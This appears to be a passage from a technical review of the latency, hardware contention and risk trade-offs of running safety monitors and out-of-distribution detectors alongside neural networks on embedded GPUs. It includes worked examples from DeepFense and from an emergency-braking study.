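Suppose a network takes 30 ms and a monitor that reads only the input takes 20 ms:

| Arrangement | Prediction ready | Check ready | Both ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, network first | 30 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| One processor, monitor first | 50 ms | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| One saturated GPU, shared equally | 50 ms | 40 ms | 50 ms |
| Separate processors | 30 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms |

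If the monitor and the network run on separate processors, the monitor adds no latency, although it still uses energy. On a saturated GPU, running them at the same time takes as long as running them in sequence, and the prediction arrives 20 ms later than if the network ran first. If the network leaves part of the GPU idle, the total time is between 30 and 50 ms.

A monitor gains less from its own processor if it has to wait for the network to compute its input. If the monitor starts *s* ms after the image arrives, both results are ready after max(30, *s* + 20) ms. This is 38 ms for a monitor that reads a layer finished at 18 ms, and 50 ms for one that needs the final output. Even when the monitor needs the final output, separate processors raise throughput from one image every 50 ms to one every 30 ms, because they can work on successive images at the same time.

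### DeepFense and dedicated circuits

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) ran up to 16 checking modules, called defenders, alongside a small image classifier to detect adversarial attacks. Most defenders are copies of the classifier, retrained so that the features of each class cluster around a centre. A defender raises an alarm if an image's features are too far from the centre of the class that the main network predicted. Another kind rebuilds the image from small patches typical of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor.

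The copies can run at the same time as the main network, because they need the predicted class only for the final comparison. The rebuilding defender needs the class to choose its patches, so it must either run after the forward pass or rebuild the image once for every class.

To combine the alarms, Rouhani and colleagues estimate how often each defender's alarms are correct. If two defenders raise an alarm and each one's alarms are correct 40% of the time, the combined probability of an attack is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The system rejects the image because this is at least 0.5. An alarm from only one of them would give a probability of 0.4, which is too low for rejection.

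The system was tested on handwritten digits against an attacker who knew how the defenders worked. Each defender's threshold was meant to reject 5% of ordinary images.

| Defenders | Attacks stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 69% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | 84% | 27.6% |

Running extra defenders on parallel circuits can avoid the added delay, but it doesn't reduce the false alarms they cause. Going from 8 defenders to 16 raised the share of attacks stopped by 3 percentage points and the share of ordinary images rejected by almost 6 points.

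On house-number images, an UltraScale FPGA ran eight defenders at 1,400 images per second, while an embedded ARM processor could run only one at that rate. The AUROC was 0.96 with eight defenders and 0.76 with one, apparently against attackers who did not know about the defenders.

Rouhani and colleagues also compared how many images the FPGAs and the GPUs of two Jetson boards processed per unit of energy. A small Zynq FPGA was 9 times as efficient as the Jetson TK1 and 2.74 times as efficient as the newer TX2. For the UltraScale, they reported factors of 45.7 over the TK1 and 41.5 over the TX2. The 41.5 may be an error, because the UltraScale was about five times as efficient as the Zynq in their other comparisons, which would give a factor of about 14. These figures don't measure the latency of a single image, and the boards and software are now old.

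Gan and colleagues later rebuilt DeepFense on their simulated accelerator. Their forward check added 89% less time than DeepFense with one defender, and its AUROC was on average 0.11 higher than that of DeepFense with 16 defenders. They wrote both implementations, so the comparison is not independent, but a check that reuses the network's activations should be faster than one that runs a copy of the network.

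### Contention on a shared GPU

More recent work is mostly about running several networks on one GPU. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) measured the highest rate at which a network could process single images without missing a deadline, first on a whole GPU and then on a partition with about half of its computing units. The times below are calculated from these rates. "Two in turn" is the time to run two such networks one after the other on the whole GPU.

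| Network and device | Whole GPU | Partition | Two in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Jetson Orin Nano | 7.9 ms | 14.3 ms | 15.7 ms |
| ViT-B/16, Jetson Orin Nano | 17.2 ms | 27.8 ms | 34.5 ms |
| ConvNeXt-Large, Jetson Orin Nano | 30.3 ms | 55.6 ms | 60.6 ms |
| ResNet-18, A100 | 7.8 ms | 8.5 ms | 15.5 ms |
| ViT-B/16, A100 | 10.5 ms | 13.2 ms | 21.1 ms |

On the Jetson, running a network and an equally large monitor in parallel would take only 8–19% less time than running them one after the other. On the A100, a large data-centre GPU, it would take 37–45% less time, because processing a single image leaves much of that GPU idle.

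Even the small saving on the Jetson is a best case, because Martín and colleagues measured these rates with nothing running in the other partition. When they ran two networks at once, the board reached its power limit of about 20 W, the GPU's clock speed dropped to about half, and the networks missed deadlines. The same partitions worked almost perfectly on a Jetson AGX Orin, which has a higher power limit.

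The type of partition also matters. Green Contexts, the method available on the Jetson boards, reserves computing units but leaves memory shared. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), used on the A100, also divides the memory. It prevented nearly all missed deadlines for medium-sized networks, but larger networks still missed some at high rates.

The CPU can be a bottleneck too. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-50 batch on an Orin Nano took 1–2 ms with one or two processes running. With four processes it took about 30 times as long, and with eight about 70 times. Sharing the GPU equally among four processes would explain only a factor of four. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute much of the rest to processes waiting for the CPU, because only three of the board's six cores handle heavy work. Their measuring tool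 halved the throughput, so the exact factors are uncertain. They found that times stay stable with at most one process for every two CPU cores. On the Orin Nano that limit is three processes, which is enough for a network and one monitor but not for five ensemble members in separate processes.

Running more copies of a network can also produce more results per second but increase their average delay. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) reports this for a drone that estimates its position from camera images. One copy of the network on a Jetson Orin NX produced 5.5 estimates per second, each taking 0.18 seconds. Adding copies raised both the rate and the delay.

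Such slowdowns are hard to predict. According to *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025), one reason is that some operations are limited by arithmetic and others by memory, so the slowdown depends on which ones run together. *DARIS* (2025) points out that planning for the worst case often reduces throughput or relies on overly pessimistic estimates.

Engineers can also decide which tasks may be late. The scheduler in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) tests each new plan before using it. If it cannot confirm that all tasks with hard deadlines will finish on time, the device returns to a schedule prepared in advance and discards the less urgent work in the rejected plan. If engineers classify the monitor as less urgent, the device will skip checks when it is busiest.

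An acceptance test based on a percentile also allows some late results. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) requires the 99th percentile of inference time to be at most 100 ms for a device that runs ten cycles per second. Such a device could pass with one late result every ten seconds.

### Holding, retracting or checking one frame behind

If the monitor needs the network's output, the system can either wait for the check or act on the prediction before the check is finished. Suppose the 30 ms network and the 20 ms monitor run on separate processors, and the camera delivers an image every 33 ms:

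| Policy | System acts after | An alarm takes effect after | Time acting on a bad prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the prediction until the check is done | 50 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms |
| Release it and retract it after an alarm | 30 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| Check one frame behind | 30 ms | 63 ms | 33 ms |

In the last policy, the system releases each prediction together with the check of the previous image. An alarm therefore takes effect only when the next prediction is ready, at 33 + 30 = 63 ms. This policy is simple to build because the system never has to cancel an action between images. The policy works for conditions that last, such as fog or a dirty lens, but an error in a single image has already affected the car by the time the alarm arrives.

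At 90 km/h, a car travels 0.5 metres in 20 ms and 0.8 metres in 33 ms. Holding makes the car travel an extra 0.5 metres before every correct reaction, while the other two policies cause a delay only when a prediction is wrong. If errors are rare and the car can undo its actions, retracting is probably the better choice. A car can release its brakes after 20 ms with little harm, but a robot cannot undo a cut. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of networks that control robots directly, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety check can delay a correct decision until it is useless, and that a filter cannot correct a physical action afterwards.

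Engineers can also choose a policy for each kind of action. For example, a car could brake immediately but wait for the check before it overtakes. None of these policies helps if the device cannot keep up. On one saturated GPU, each image needs 50 ms of work but a new one arrives every 33 ms, so the system has to skip images or checks.

The system also needs a rule for checks that do not finish in time. If 1% of checks are late and the system accepts those predictions, 1% of predictions go unchecked. If it rejects them instead, it can lose up to 1% of its correct predictions.

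### A risk model for emergency braking

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, combine wrong and late results in one measure. In their system, an object detector looks for vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and an OOD detector checks the same images. The car brakes if either gives a positive result. There are two ways to fail:

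- *E*₀: the car does not brake although there is a hazard.
- *E*₁: the car brakes although there is no hazard.

The risk is the probability of each failure times its severity *S*, added up:

risk = *P*(*E*₀) × *S*(*E*₀) + *P*(*E*₁) × *S*(*E*₁)

Yuhas and Easwaran assign a severity of 3 to *E*₀, which can lead to a head-on collision, and 1 to *E*₁, which can cause another car to hit this one from behind. If *E*₀ occurs on 2% of images and *E*₁ on 6%, the risk is 0.02 × 3 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.12.

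Without an OOD detector, *E*₀ occurs when the object detector overlooks a hazard or gives its result too late. With an OOD detector, *E*₀ occurs only if that detector also gives no alarm or is late. But *E*₁ becomes more likely, because a positive result from either detector is enough to make the car brake. The model makes these assumptions:

- The system has to choose between braking and not braking, and a correct choice carries no risk.
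- Braking always avoids the hazard.
- The results for successive images are independent.
- If a detector misses its deadline, the device discards its work, and the missed deadline does not cause braking.
- Whether the OOD detector is late does not depend on what the image shows.
- When both detectors are on time, their results are independent.

Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that successive images are not independent in practice. Under the last assumption, the formulas use only the total share of images that the OOD detector flags, so a device that flagged the same share at random would have the same calculated risk. A real OOD detector should mostly flag the rainy images on which the object detector is more likely to fail, so the model probably underestimates the OOD detector's benefit in this respect.

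The published formulas may also exaggerate the benefit. Without the OOD detector, every late result counts towards *E*₀, even when there is no hazard, whereas with the detector, only late results during a hazard count. The formula for the combined system also subtracts conditional probabilities where joint probabilities seem to be needed. This may be a misprint, but the formula as printed could greatly reduce the calculated number of overlooked hazards.

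### The experiment behind the 42.3% reduction

Yuhas and Easwaran tested the system on a 2 GB Jetson Nano with images from a driving simulator, to which they added different amounts of rain. The object detector was YOLOv7-tiny, and the OOD detector was either a reconstruction-based autoencoder or the encoder of a β-VAE. The board could not run both networks on the GPU at once. Yuhas and Easwaran ran the OOD detector first, because the object detector occupied the GPU for nearly all the available time.

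*Demo Abstract* (2022) describes an earlier robot test in which the same researchers saw this conflict. The OOD detector always responded within 800 ms and stopped the robot in time, but the object detector became much slower when the programs ran together.

The braking study searched for the image sizes, detector type and alarm thresholds that gave the lowest risk. The combined system was not allowed to keep the GPU busy for a larger share of the time, on average, than the object detector alone did.

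| | Object detector alone | Combined | Combined, longer deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 250 ms | 250 ms | 333 ms |
| Object detector's image size | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| OOD detector's image size | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Average GPU utilization | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.665 |
| Risk | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |

The object detector had to use smaller images to leave time for the OOD detector, but the risk still fell. Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%, which appears to be the absolute drop of 0.423. The relative reduction is 67%. With a deadline of 200 ms, no combination met the requirements. A longer deadline of 333 ms did not lower the risk further, which suggests that detection errors had become a bigger problem than missed deadlines. The β-VAE always gave a lower risk than the reconstruction-based autoencoder, which often missed its deadline.

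More than half of the remaining risk came from needless braking. Needless braking has a severity of 1, so the car braked needlessly on more than 10.5% of images and missed hazards on less than 3.5%. At four images per second, the system would signal needless braking about every 2.4 seconds on average. A practical system would have to filter these signals, which would delay braking. Heavy rain was far more common in the simulated images than on most roads, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

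### When a detector makes the system less safe

As a simplified example of how much delay a system can tolerate, suppose a network misses 5% of hazards because its prediction is wrong and another 1% because it is late. An OOD detector is on time in 90% of cases and, when on time, flags 60% of the hazards the network misses. It therefore catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the missed hazards and leaves 46%.

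The detector shares the GPU with the network, so the network is late more often. If the 5% of wrong predictions stays the same and *l* is the new percentage of late ones, then

missed hazards = (5% + *l*) × 0.46

| Late predictions | Missed hazards |
|---|---|
| 1% (without the detector) | 6.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 4% | 4.1% |
| 8% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% |

The break-even point is *l* = 6%/0.46 − 5%, or about 8.0%. Above this, the car misses more hazards with the detector than without it. A weaker detector allows less delay. If it caught only 30% of the missed hazards, the break-even point would fall to 6%/0.7 − 5%, or about 3.6%.

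This calculation assumes that the network and the detector are late independently. On a busy device, the same images may delay both. Suppose the network is late for 4% of hazards and the detector is late for all of them too. If the detector is still on time for 90% of hazards overall, it is on time for 90/96 of the other hazards and catches 56% of the wrong predictions. The car then misses 4% + 5% × 0.44 = 6.2% of hazards, slightly more than without the detector.

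Needless braking lowers the break-even point further. With independent delays and 4% late predictions, missed hazards fall by 1.86 percentage points. At a severity of 3, this saves as much risk as needless braking adds if it occurs 5.58 times for every 100 hazards. The share of hazard-free images on which the detector can cause needless braking therefore depends on how common hazards are:

| Images with a hazard | Highest acceptable rate of added needless braking | At four images per second |
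|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6% of hazard-free images | One every 4.5 seconds |
| 10% | 0.62% | One every 40 seconds |
| 1% | 0.056% | One every 7.4 minutes |

If hazards are rare, even a detector with few false alarms can raise the total risk. The acceptable false-alarm rate is proportional to the ratio of the severity of a missed hazard to that of needless braking. The table assumes a missed hazard is three times as bad, so if it were 30 times as bad, the rates would be ten times as high.
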